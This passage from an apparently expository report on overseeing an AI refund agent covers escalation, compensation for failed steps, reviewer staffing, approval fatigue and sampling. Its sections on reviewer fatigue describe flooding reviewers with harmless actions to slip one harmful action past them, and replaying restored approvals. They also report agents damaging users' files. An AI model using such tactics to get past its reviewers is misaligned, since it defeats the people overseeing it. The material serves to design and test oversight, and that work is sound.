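The agent had no rule to stop after a fixed number of failures and hand the record to a person. It made more than four calls a second at roughly $3.30 each, so a limit of 200 calls would have kept the bill below $700. The limit should cover all calls on a case, not just repeats of the same call, because an agent that tries a slightly different correction each time may never exceed a limit on identical retries. Ordinary software should do the counting, because Chen and colleagues found that agents often carry on when they need outside help.

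A spending alert would probably have come too late. The technology news site InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service records a call within minutes, but that the cost appears in billing data a day later. So a firm that wants to catch a loop while it is running has to watch the number of calls.

A limit on calls would not have prevented all of the damage, because the agent could write directly to internal billing databases and even its first few corrections might have disrupted transactions. Churchill argues that the agent only needed to read the ledger and propose changes, which a person or a second check could then apply.

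### Handing the case to a named queue

The system should send each exception to people who can resolve it. The espresso machine refund should go to employees authorized to approve refunds above $500, an injury claim to the legal team, and a repeated software error to an engineer. If all three go to a general inbox, the first person to open a case often won't have the authority or knowledge to settle it.

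Like the checker in Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer shouldn't have to rely on the agent's explanation. Holloran recommends showing the exact values in the call and using ordinary code to work out the effect. His example is "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", a mistake that a reviewer would spot at once but couldn't see in a sentence about processing the customer's refund.

For the espresso machine, the screen would show the $900 price, yesterday's $450 refund, the proposed $450 refund, the card, the customer's own messages and the rule that held the payment. It should also list what the agent has tried, so the reviewer doesn't ask the customer for the same photograph again.

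If the reviewer refuses a call, the agent needs a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total". It can then correct the call or explain the decision to the customer instead of submitting the same call again. Corrected calls should also count toward the call limit.

### When nobody answers

How long a case waits depends mostly on how many reviewers are on duty, but the retailer can decide in advance what happens at each deadline:

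| Time | Espresso machine case |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The software saves the case, sends it to the large-refund queue and tells the customer to expect an answer that day |
| 12:00 | Nobody has opened it, so it goes to a named substitute |
| 16:00 | Nobody has decided, so the default applies |

In *Deadline-based Escalation in Process-Aware Information Systems*, van der Aalst, Rosemann and Dumas describe several ways to deal with late work. A firm can change the route a case takes, change who works on it, or ask for less data, for instance by deciding without a photograph that the customer never sent. Russell and colleagues add compensation for the delay. In their example, a warehouse worker misses the deadline for collecting the goods in an order. The software gives the job to somebody else and checks whether the order can still leave within 48 hours. If it can't, the customer gets a small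 account credit.

The default could be to pay, refuse or keep waiting, and the best choice depends on the amount. Suppose 70% of the claims in the queue are valid, refusing an honest customer costs $120 as before, and each extra day of waiting costs $10 in lost goodwill.

| Default | Expected cost, $15 claim | Expected cost, $450 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $4.50 | $135 |
| Refuse | $84 | $84 |
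| Wait another day | $10 | $10 |

The retailer should pay the $15 claim and let the $450 claim wait until a second deadline, then pass it to the decision owner. Refusing is a poor default for both claims, since customers would lose money because the retailer was short of staff. Fraudsters who notice that small claims are paid by default can send many of them when the queue is full, so the retailer should limit the total it pays out this way each day.

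### When to fail closed

A check can also fail to return a result, and the retailer must then choose between stopping the action and letting it through. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, makes failing closed the general rule, meaning that an action goes ahead only if it has passed every relevant check. This is right for most payments, because a customer who waits a day for $450 suffers less than a retailer that sends it to a thief.

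Blocking an action does more harm when the action would have prevented a loss. Suppose several customers report that a blender overheats, and the agent proposes to halt shipments. If the approval system is down, failing closed means the retailer keeps shipping the blender. It would be better for the agent to halt shipments at once and have a person review the decision afterwards, since shipments are easy to resume.

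Stopping halfway can also do harm. If the agent has cancelled a customer's replacement but hasn't yet paid her refund, stopping leaves her with neither. The retailer therefore has to work out, for each point in the process, whether it is safer to wait, finish or undo the earlier steps.

Failing open for small amounts only is often a reasonable compromise. When a credit check fails in Russell and colleagues' order example, the software moves on to the next step if the customer needs less than $100 of credit, but repeats the check for larger amounts. Besides allowing or denying an action, Tallam's architecture can pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, or modify, defer or roll back the action. If the retailer's fraud check broke down, the retailer could narrow the agent's permissions to refunds of up to $20 until someone repaired the check.

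### Approvals for one exact action

At 15:00 a supervisor approves the $450 espresso machine refund. If the software records only that she approved a refund on this order, the agent could resume with a call for a different amount or a different card, and the approval would appear to cover it. The record should contain the exact order, amount and card she saw, and the approval should work only once. Before paying, the software compares these details with the call and sends the case back to her if any of them differ.

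An approval should also expire. Suppose the payment system is down when the supervisor approves the refund, and the case resumes three days later. By then the bank may have reversed the original payment, or another employee may have sent the customer a new machine, so the refund may no longer be justified. In Tallam's architecture, each of an agent's permissions can have a time limit, and only unexpired ones count.

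The facts can change before an approval expires, so the software also has to rerun all the fixed rules on fresh data immediately before it pays. Holloran adds that the software should recheck the approver's authority then, because people change roles while cases wait. A support worker who isn't allowed to issue a $5,000 refund by hand shouldn't be able to issue one by approving an agent's request.

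Restoring an old copy of a case can undo these precautions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists "authority resurrection" among the attacks that exploit restored states. For example, if the saved copy contains an unused approval, restoring it after the payment makes the approval look unused again. The retailer should store approvals where restoring the agent's state can't affect them.

The case then has to end in a definite state, such as paid, refused or withdrawn, and the customer has to hear which. Churchill's firm requires every agent job to finish as shipped, blocked or killed, so that none can run forever unnoticed.

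### Undoing a refund that fails halfway

Many refunds take several steps, and a failure can leave some of them done and others not. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, dealt with this problem in databases. Some jobs take hours or days, and a database that treated such a job as a single unit would keep other users waiting for the records it had touched. They proposed splitting the job into short steps, $T_1$ to $T_n$, and giving each step except the last a compensating action, $C_1$ to $C_{n-1}$. They called such a job a saga. The database guarantees that it will run one of two sequences:

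$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \quad\text{or}\quad T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$$

Either every step succeeds, or the database offsets the completed steps in reverse order.

Suppose the customer with the cracked blender accepted a replacement but now wants her money back.

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel the replacement | Order the replacement again |
| 2 | Take back the 40 loyalty points from the purchase | Add 40 points |
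| 3 | Refund $40 to her card | None needed, because this is the last step |

The third step fails because she has closed the card account. The software adds the 40 points and then orders the replacement again.

A compensating action reverses the effect of a step without restoring the exact state from before. Say the customer had 100 points at the start and 60 after step two, then earned 25 from another purchase. Adding 40 gives her the correct total of 125, whereas resetting her balance to 100 would wipe out the 25 new points. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the software has to cancel a booking by subtracting one from the current number of reservations, because other passengers may have booked since.

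Undoing the completed steps isn't always the best response. The customer asked for money, and the compensating actions give her a blender she no longer wants. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, which keeps the completed steps and finishes the rest. The agent could ask her for another account to pay into, though a person should approve the payment because the retailer may not be able to get it back.

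The retailer could also leave less to undo by putting reversible steps before the payment and, after it, steps that can be repeated until they succeed. Mehrotra and colleagues distinguished these two kinds of step in 1992. The retailer would cancel the replacement, pay the $40, and then take back the points. If the payment failed, the software would only have to restore the replacement.

Compensating actions can fail too. If the replacement has sold out, ordering it again won't help. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest either preparing an alternative, such as offering a similar model, or having a person repair the case. They admit that manual repair is inelegant but consider it practical.

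### Compensation when an agent chooses the steps

An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so a developer can't plan how to undo every possible sequence in advance, as a saga's designer can. Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, handles this by logging each tool call and, if the task can't be completed, undoing the calls in reverse order. In their example, an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car. RAC retries the car booking, then looks for an alternative, and if both fail, cancels the hotel and the flight. It needs a list that pairs each tool with the one that reverses it, such as "book flight" with "cancel flight", and it takes the cancellation details from the logged call.

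Leaving all of this to a language model is riskier, because the model may choose the wrong action to undo a step or make up a booking number. It also takes longer and requires the models to process more text. In tests on complex problems, Perera and colleagues found RAC to be 1.5 to 8 or more times better on both measures than recovery led by a language model. They were testing their own system, but the direction of the result is plausible because ordinary software can log and reverse calls with little computation.

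If RAC can't find an opposite for a tool, it treats the tool as having changed nothing. That is true of looking up an order, but not of emailing a customer. The retailer's refund desk should instead treat any tool without a listed opposite as irreversible, unless somebody has confirmed that it only reads data.

The compensating action may also need permission, because an agent that reclaims $40 from the wrong customer has made a new mistake. In *Agent libOS*, any compensating action would need separate authorisation, just like the original action.

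### What the retailer can't undo

*Always-On Agents* points out that payments, messages and deletions often cannot be undone, because their effects are outside the agent's control. The retailer can sometimes offset those effects, but usually only in part.

| Action | Possible offset | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund to a card | Ask the customer to return it | She may refuse |
| Store credit | Cancel it | Whatever she has already spent |
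| Wrong message | Send a correction | She may have acted on the first one |
| Deleted order record | Restore a separate backup | Changes made since the backup |
| Customer's data sent to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | The stranger has seen it |

*Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensation is prohibitively expensive. Suppose an attempt to reclaim a refund takes $15 of staff time and works 30% of the time. Trying to reclaim a $40 refund recovers $12 on average, a net loss of $3, while trying to reclaim a $450 refund recovers $135, a net gain of $120. The $40 refund is therefore irreversible under this definition, and the retailer should include such losses in its error costs instead of counting on getting the money back.

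Some mistakes are discovered only long after the case has closed. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (1990) discusses transactions that looked correct when the system completed them but later proved mistaken for reasons outside the system. For example, a courier might wrongly list 300 delivered parcels as lost, and the agent might refund them all. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The retailer could then find those 300 refunds by searching for the courier's list, without checking every refund from that month.

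### From exceptions to new rules

If reviewers nearly always decide a recurring exception the same way, the retailer is paying for reviews it may not need. Suppose it holds 40 claims a day for review in which the courier's record confirms the damage. Over ten days, reviewers approve 398 of the 400. A rule that pays such claims automatically would save $200 a day in reviews and cost about $8 a day in wrong payments of $40 each.

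Researchers worked on finding such patterns long before language models. Russell and colleagues mention projects that mined the logs of past exceptions, and others that matched each new exception with a similar old one. They also cite "ripple-down rules", a method that attaches each new rule to the older rule it corrects, so that the new rule applies only where the older one would have. Fractal, which sells software for reconciling financial records, advertises a product that finds recurring exceptions, helps reviewers define new rules, and learns continuously from what analysts approve and override.

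That kind of learning can turn a one-off exception into a general rule. Suppose the limit for refunds is 30 days after the order, but an employee refunds a customer after 45 days because she had been in hospital. If the software learns that the claim was paid but not why, it may start paying other late claims. With 100 such claims a day at $40 each, the refunds would cost $4,000 a day, as much as the retailer spends on all its human reviews. Agents that keep notes from earlier cases can make the same mistake without a learning system, as the lost-parcel refunds in *MemEvoBench* illustrated.

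Past approvals can also mislead because reviewers don't see a random sample of cases. For example, they might have approved 18 of the last 20 late claims they saw, but only customers with a good excuse had asked for a person, and the agent had refused everyone else. A rule based on those 20 cases would apply to all late claims, including those with no excuse.

Reviewers should therefore record why they departed from the usual outcome, especially whether they think the rule is wrong or are making a concession to one customer. Software can then exclude the concessions, look for patterns in the remaining cases and propose rules based on them. Before a proposed rule takes effect, the retailer can test it on last month's claims, including those the agent refused, to see how many more claims the retailer would pay. The decision owner should then approve the rule's exact wording and set a review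 date.

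## Human reviewers: how many are needed and what they catch

The refund desk sends 80 cases an hour to human reviewers, who need enough time to open each case and enough attention to notice what is wrong with it. The retailer can calculate in advance how many reviewers it needs, but it has to test them to find out how many errors they catch. Published tests of other reviewers have had discouraging results.

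### How many reviewers 80 cases an hour need

Suppose 80 cases arrive each hour and a review takes five minutes on average, so one person completes 12 an hour. Six reviewers complete 72, eight fewer than arrive, so 80 customers are still waiting after a ten-hour day. Seven can complete 84, which is enough on average, but cases arrive unevenly, and some take two minutes while others take fifteen. A queue forms whenever several slow cases coincide, and it clears slowly because seven reviewers have so little spare time.

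The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the average wait in 1917, for telephone exchanges. With $c$ reviewers who each complete $\mu$ cases an hour, and $\lambda$ new cases an hour, the formula is

$$\text{average wait} = \frac{C}{c\mu-\lambda}, \qquad C = \frac{\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}{\sum_{k=0}^{c-1}\frac{a^k}{k!}+\frac{a^c}{c!}\cdot\frac{c}{c-a}}, \qquad a=\frac{\lambda}{\mu}.$$

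$C$ is the probability that every reviewer is busy when a new case arrives. With seven reviewers, $C$ is 0.86. Dividing it by the spare capacity of four reviews an hour gives an average wait of 0.215 hours, or about 13 minutes.

| Reviewers | 8% of requests escalated (80 an hour) | 10% escalated (100 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Backlog grows by 8 an hour | Backlog grows by 28 an hour |
| 7 | 13 minutes | Backlog grows by 16 an hour |
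| 8 | 2 minutes | Backlog grows by 4 an hour |
| 9 | 40 seconds | 6 minutes |

These are long-run averages for random arrivals and handling times. A desk of seven people that starts each morning with an empty queue would do somewhat better than these averages, but it would do worse during a surge. If a courier's failure brings 120 cases in one hour, even eight reviewers end that hour 24 cases behind and need another hour and a half to catch up.

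Eight reviewers can't keep up if escalations rise from 8% to 10% of requests. Even a second model that wrongly holds just 1% of automatic decisions would add about 9 cases an hour and raise the average wait for review from 2 minutes to about 7 with the same eight reviewers.

Short waits require idle reviewer time, which the retailer pays for. At $5 for five minutes' work, a reviewer costs $60 an hour, so eight cost $4,800 a day instead of the $4,000 assumed so far. Each review therefore costs $6 instead of $5, which lowers the escalation threshold from 0.90 to 0.88.

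### When one question delays another

One extra case an hour raises the average wait from 13 minutes to 18 with seven reviewers, but adds about 14 seconds with eight. Whether a case is worth escalating therefore depends on what other cases are waiting, as well as on how unsure the agent is.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?*, the October 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, models this choice for several agents that can question the same person. Each agent's task lacks one fact. In every period the agent can search the records for it or do other work on the task, and it can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns a penalty to each delay, search, question and answer, and the aim is to minimize the expected total.

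Searching becomes less promising with each failure. If the fact is in the records with probability $p$, and a search finds it with probability $\alpha$ when it is there, the chance of success after $k$ failed searches is

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the first search works 30% of the time, the second 21% and the third 14%, so at some point asking becomes more efficient than searching again.

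In the model, an agent with other work to do should often ask a person sooner than an agent without any. Suppose the refund agent needs to know whether an unwritten product recall covers a blender. If it still has to check the courier's record and draft a reply, it can ask a supervisor at once and do those jobs while it waits. An agent with nothing else to do loses less by searching for the answer first. In one of the paper's examples, adding one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also increase the number of answers people give, while lowering the total cost. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent uses people's time well.

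Wang and colleagues also prove that no priority score based on each task alone always gives the right order. In their example, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. With only these two waiting, the person should answer A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and free the person for the third task. The order is simple only when every task is stuck until the person answers, in which case the person should start with the task whose delay does the most harm.

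The method calculates how much each pair of tasks would delay one another and adds up these costs. In 864 small simulated cases, its cost was on average within 0.07% of the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three simple rules for when to ask. The researchers also had language models carry out purchasing tasks. When searching was expensive, the method saved an average of 11% compared with a version that ignored the other tasks if the person was rarely available, but nothing if the person was always available. The 11% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely among them.

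The model assumes that people always answer correctly and never tire. It also deals with missing facts, while many refund exceptions call for judgement. The retailer could still apply part of it by letting the agent keep working on an escalated case and withdraw the escalation if, for example, the customer sends the missing photograph.

### What 1,053 testers approved

In August 2026, when Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it published the best-known recent measurement of how well people review agents. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

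| Dangerous commands | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked by testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Blocked by auto mode's checking model | 937 | 89.0% |
| Blocked by at least one of them | 943 | 89.6% |

Testers blocked only six commands that the model allowed, so adding their review to the model's would have improved the result by about half a percentage point. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed the same. This decline in attention among people who have to approve many mostly harmless actions is called approval fatigue.

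There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a refund desk. Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers were working on somebody else's code in a setting where mistakes could do no damage. The prompts presumably interrupted the coding task they had come to finish, whereas a refund reviewer's whole job is to look at the case. The decline over a session could also partly reflect differences between people, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

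Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different things. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is more informative. A plan is easier to disagree with than a routine command, but users evidently still read some of what they approve.

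*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study from outside Anthropic, examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the action was approved automatically, a setting some users had switched on to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. For instance, approving a routine-looking request to run a setup script allows whatever code the script contains. Because the study examined only reports of damage, it can't show how often review works.

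The 13.6% is still a useful warning for the refund desk. In the retailer's calibration sample, 70% of the low-confidence decisions were right. If the same holds for the 800 cases escalated each day, 240 of the agent's proposals are wrong, and catching them all would save $12,000 a day. Reviewers who caught 13.6% of the errors would save about $1,600 and cost $4,800. To cover their cost, they would have to catch at least 40%, about three times the testers' rate, without refusing correct proposals.

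### Automation bias in office work

People defer to software even when they aren't tired. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A reviewer who pays a false claim because the agent recommended it makes an error of commission, and one who overlooks a bank reversal because the agent didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

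*Bias in the Loop* is the experiment closest to ordinary office checking. In it, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports against the original tables, and either accepted each figure or flagged it as incorrect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

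Expert reviewers have this problem too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that the 1,300-plus teachers in the study were significantly less likely to correct an unfairly harsh score when they believed it came from AI. The equivalent at a refund desk is a reviewer who lets an honest customer's refund be refused because the AI agent proposed refusing it.

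What a firm calls its software may matter too. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group study in which nearly a third of managers described AI as a teammate or an employee. The researchers asked more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals to assess the same workplace document, which contained several errors, and attributed it to a person for some and to AI for others. Fortune concludes that treating AI as an employee makes people worse at their jobs.

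Other evidence suggests that people check more carefully when the work is their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared earlier experiments, of which nine found automation bias and four didn't. The four that didn't all used experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Most of those that found strong bias used paid online workers with no stake in the answer, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. This supports the view that Anthropic's testers did worse than developers would on their own systems. Refund reviewers fall somewhere in between, because they know the work but each sees about 100 cases a day and loses nothing personally when one goes wrong.

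### When more reviews catch fewer errors

If reviewers tire, escalating more cases can let more errors through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by programming agents and a reviewer whose reliability after $n$ reviews is

$$r(n) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1-0.02\times\max(0,\,n-K)\bigr).$$

The reviewer's accuracy is 100% for the first $K$ cases, then falls by two percentage points with each further case until it reaches 20%. With $K = 50$, the system let the fewest dangerous actions through (22%) when it escalated 72% of all actions. When it escalated everything, 39% of the dangerous actions got through.

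The same assumptions give a similar result at the refund desk. Eight reviewers see 100 cases each, and the retailer could use their idle time to review another 160 cases a day. The agent gets 10% of those additional cases wrong.

| | 800 cases reviewed | 960 cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals under review | 240 | 256 |
| Average share caught | 76% | 66% |
| Wrong proposals caught | 181 | 170 |
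| Errors that get through, including any in the extra 160 cases | 75 | 86 |

The additional reviews take attention away from the riskier cases, so 11 more errors get through each day. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, so the numbers show only that this can happen. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests a different curve and means that tiredness explains only a small part of their failure.

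Attackers can also exploit reviewer fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hides one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the system escalated 88% of the harmless actions, sending 50 of them was enough to get the harmful one approved 40% of the time. When it escalated 26%, the attack didn't work until the attacker sent about 100. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that researchers at Google DeepMind expect real attacks designed to cause approval fatigue. A fraudster could send dozens of odd $15 claims before the $450 one they want approved, so the retailer should limit how many cases from linked accounts reach the same reviewer.

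### Taking over a conversation at Taobao

Reviewers who take over a conversation have to win back the customer as well as find the right answer. Wang and colleagues analysed a Taobao field experiment in which Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise the AI agent, while 345 worked without it. The researchers matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones handled by people alone.

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Rating (out of 5) | Repeat contact within a week | Length of chat |
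|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flagged a problem beyond the agent | 44% | No clear change | No clear change | 21% longer |
| Software flagged an annoyed customer | 9% | Down 0.93 | Up 6.0 points | 50% longer |
| Worker stepped in without an alert | 12% | Down 0.52 | Down 3.2 points | 10% longer |
| Nobody took over | 35% | Down 0.86 | No clear change | 48% shorter |

The lengths are ordinary percentages converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates, so they differ from the figures in its text. The 3.2-point fall in repeat contacts is only weakly significant and could be due to chance.

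The researchers' main explanation is timing. Alerts about technical problems and most takeovers that workers started themselves came early, when customers were still fairly calm. Alerts about annoyed customers came late, after a series of useless exchanges. After these late alerts, workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 after a technical alert, though they expressed as much sympathy. The researchers think workers put in less effort because the chat already seemed beyond saving. When workers stepped in early without an alert, they put in about as much effort as after a technical alert.

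This evidence is suggestive, because Alibaba randomised which workers had the agent, not when they took over. The researchers matched chats on things like the type of problem and the tone of the customer's first message, but they couldn't match on how annoyed the customer would become later, so the group with angry customers contains chats that had already gone badly. Ratings also fell by 0.86 in chats where nobody took over, even though those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem. Some of the lower ratings therefore probably reflect dislike of the agent's manner, which no reviewer could have fully repaired.

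The workers handled about three chats at once, and most of their chats were too unusual for the agent. Ratings for those chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because workers switched away from them less often. A separate team of supervisors might notice annoyed customers sooner, but it would deal only with customers the agent had served badly and could become less familiar with ordinary cases. A retailer with only eight reviewers would probably do better to have them both supervise the agent and handle their own chats, and to improve the alerts.

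### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

A firm can also set up reviews that give reviewers no time to examine each case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. Software compared the treatment on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the patient's diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a Cigna doctor for denial. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 of them. A former Cigna doctor described signing off 50 at a time in ten seconds, without opening a patient's file.

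At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at the refund desk's five minutes each. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, and it expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a patient who was himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 vitamin D test. Cigna upheld the denial once, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

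Cigna (2023) responded that the media had misrepresented a process for paying doctors faster. In a longer statement, Cigna says PxDx covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, PxDx matches codes without using AI and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. Doctors can resubmit a claim with a corrected code, and most patients owe nothing extra. Cigna also says its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

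Much of this is relevant to how much harm the system did, but it doesn't answer the criticism of the reviews. The 94% are payments that needed no doctor, and the statement gives no other figure for the time doctors spent on the remaining 6%. A doctor can't apply medical judgement in 1.2 seconds, and if matching codes is enough to justify a denial without it, the signature adds nothing.

No court has decided yet whether Cigna broke the law. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims. The judge allowed other claims to proceed, partly because Cigna's own rules required a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).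 The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which both sides filed in August, lists a trial date of 30 November 2027.

Another Cigna reviewer, former medical director Debby Day, did check her files. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024), she describes finding the wrong patient, body part or disease in files that nurses had prepared. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient when her newborn needed the epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. She said her managers put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. This is her account, but such pressure is predictable when reviewers are measured mainly by speed.

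### Making reviews worth having

Reducing approval fatigue by sending people fewer prompts probably isn't enough, given how much Anthropic's testers missed while they were fresh. Changing what people review may help more. The *Singapore Consensus* lists alternatives to approving every step, including reviewing a plan before the agent starts, flagging irreversible actions and letting people modify a proposal. At the refund desk, a reviewer should see one screen per case that covers the refund, the replacement and any store credit, instead of three separate requests. This also makes it easier to notice that the customer would get both a new blender and her money back.

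Reviewers need evidence they can check for themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a person involved is a meaningful safeguard only if that person can independently see what is happening. A well-written explanation from the agent can make oversight worse. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased people's reliance on AI, and reduced it only when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. A reviewer who has the photograph can check "The photograph shows a crack in the jug" in a second, whereas "The customer's history is consistent with an honest claim" mostly invites her to agree.

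Refusing should also take no more effort than approving. *Bias in the Loop* suggests that more wrong payments will go through if a reviewer can approve with one click but has to type a reason to refuse. The agent needs a reason for a refusal, so the retailer could let reviewers pick from a short list of reasons for either decision.

Reviewers can also decide before they see what the agent proposed, which *Trusting the Tool* cites as a way to reduce over-reliance. This takes longer because reviewers have to work out the answer themselves, so the retailer might use it only for refunds above $500 and proposals to refuse a customer.

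None of these measures shows how many errors reviewers catch. To estimate that, the retailer can copy Anthropic's method and plant cases with known mistakes, making sure that approving one never moves money. Planting ten a day among 800 cases would cost $50 in reviewers' time. If reviewers caught 150 of the 200 cases planted over 20 days, their true catch rate would probably be between 69% and 81%. Each of the eight reviewers would have seen only about 25 planted cases, too few to rank the reviewers fairly. The planted cases need to look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. The retailer should also plant some unusual but correct proposals, to check that reviewers aren't catching mistakes just by refusing too many cases.

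If reviewers miss too many of the planted cases, giving them more time may be worth the money. At six minutes a case instead of five, each reviewer completes ten an hour, so eight reviewers would have no spare time and the queue would keep growing. A ninth would bring the average wait down to about four minutes and cost $600 a day. That pays off if the extra minute prevents errors in 12 more cases a day, or 1.5% of the total.

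Time won't help reviewers who expect trouble for disagreeing with the AI. TechRadar's *Workers are being punished for ignoring AI advice* reports a controlled experiment by the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin in which managers penalised workers for overriding AI recommendations, even when the workers' judgement was better. A refund reviewer should be able to refuse the agent's proposal without a supervisor's permission, and her manager should judge her by how she handles the planted cases as well as by how many reviews she completes.

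## Keeping speed: later checks, sampling and automatic stops

The retailer's reviewers can handle about 800 requests a day, and tests of other reviewers suggest they will miss many of the errors. The other 9,200 decisions take effect within seconds. To keep that speed, the retailer can check some decisions afterwards and limit how much the agent can lose before anybody notices a fault.

### Four moments for a check

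Suppose a faulty update makes 5% of the automatic decisions wrong. At 920 decisions an hour, that means 46 errors, which cost $2,300. The retailer's total loss depends on when it checks.

| Moment | Delay for the customer | Harm before detection | Suitable decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, minutes or hours for a person | None from errors the check catches | Refunds above $500, deletions |
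| During a 30-minute hold | 30 minutes | None if somebody spots the fault in time | Refunds to a new card |
| Within an hour, with the power to reverse | None | Up to 46 errors, or $2,300 | Store credit, changes to an order |
| In a sample the next day | None | A day's 460 errors, or $23,000 | Small, frequent refunds |

A hold delays a payment after the agent approves it. The software sends the payment when the hold ends unless a person or program cancels it, so nobody has to approve each one. Holds help most with faults that show up only across several cases. One $40 refund to a new card looks ordinary, but software can detect when twenty customers ask for refunds to the same card within half an hour. If nobody checks for such patterns, the hold only delays the customer's payment.

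Checking an action soon after it happens works well only if the retailer can still reverse it. The retailer can cancel store credit that a customer hasn't spent, but trying to recover a card refund often gets nothing back. Next-day samples are mainly useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong, which the retailer needs to know before deciding how much else to check. They come too late to prevent most losses.

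### What a clean sample proves

Suppose employees review 300 of the day's 9,200 automatic decisions, chosen at random, and find no errors. The agent may still have made some. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. A higher error rate would make that result even less likely, so 1% is roughly the 95% upper confidence limit for the error rate. The agent could therefore still be making up to about 92 wrong decisions a day, at a cost of about $4,600.

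The rule of three is a shortcut for this calculation. If $n$ random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug researchers use it to set an upper limit on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

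| Cases reviewed, none wrong | Upper limit on error rate | Wrong decisions still possible per day | Cost of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 92 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 28 | $5,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | $15,000 |

Reviewing 3,000 cases in one day would cost far more than the errors it could rule out. The retailer could instead review 300 a day for ten days, which gives the same upper limit on the average error rate over that period, although the rate on a single day could be higher.

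The rule also works for subgroups. If 30 of the 300 customers used a translation tool and reviewers find no errors, the error rate for customers who use the tool could still be as high as about 10%. The rule assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only 75%, the limit for the whole sample rises from 1% to 1.33%, or about 123 wrong decisions a day.

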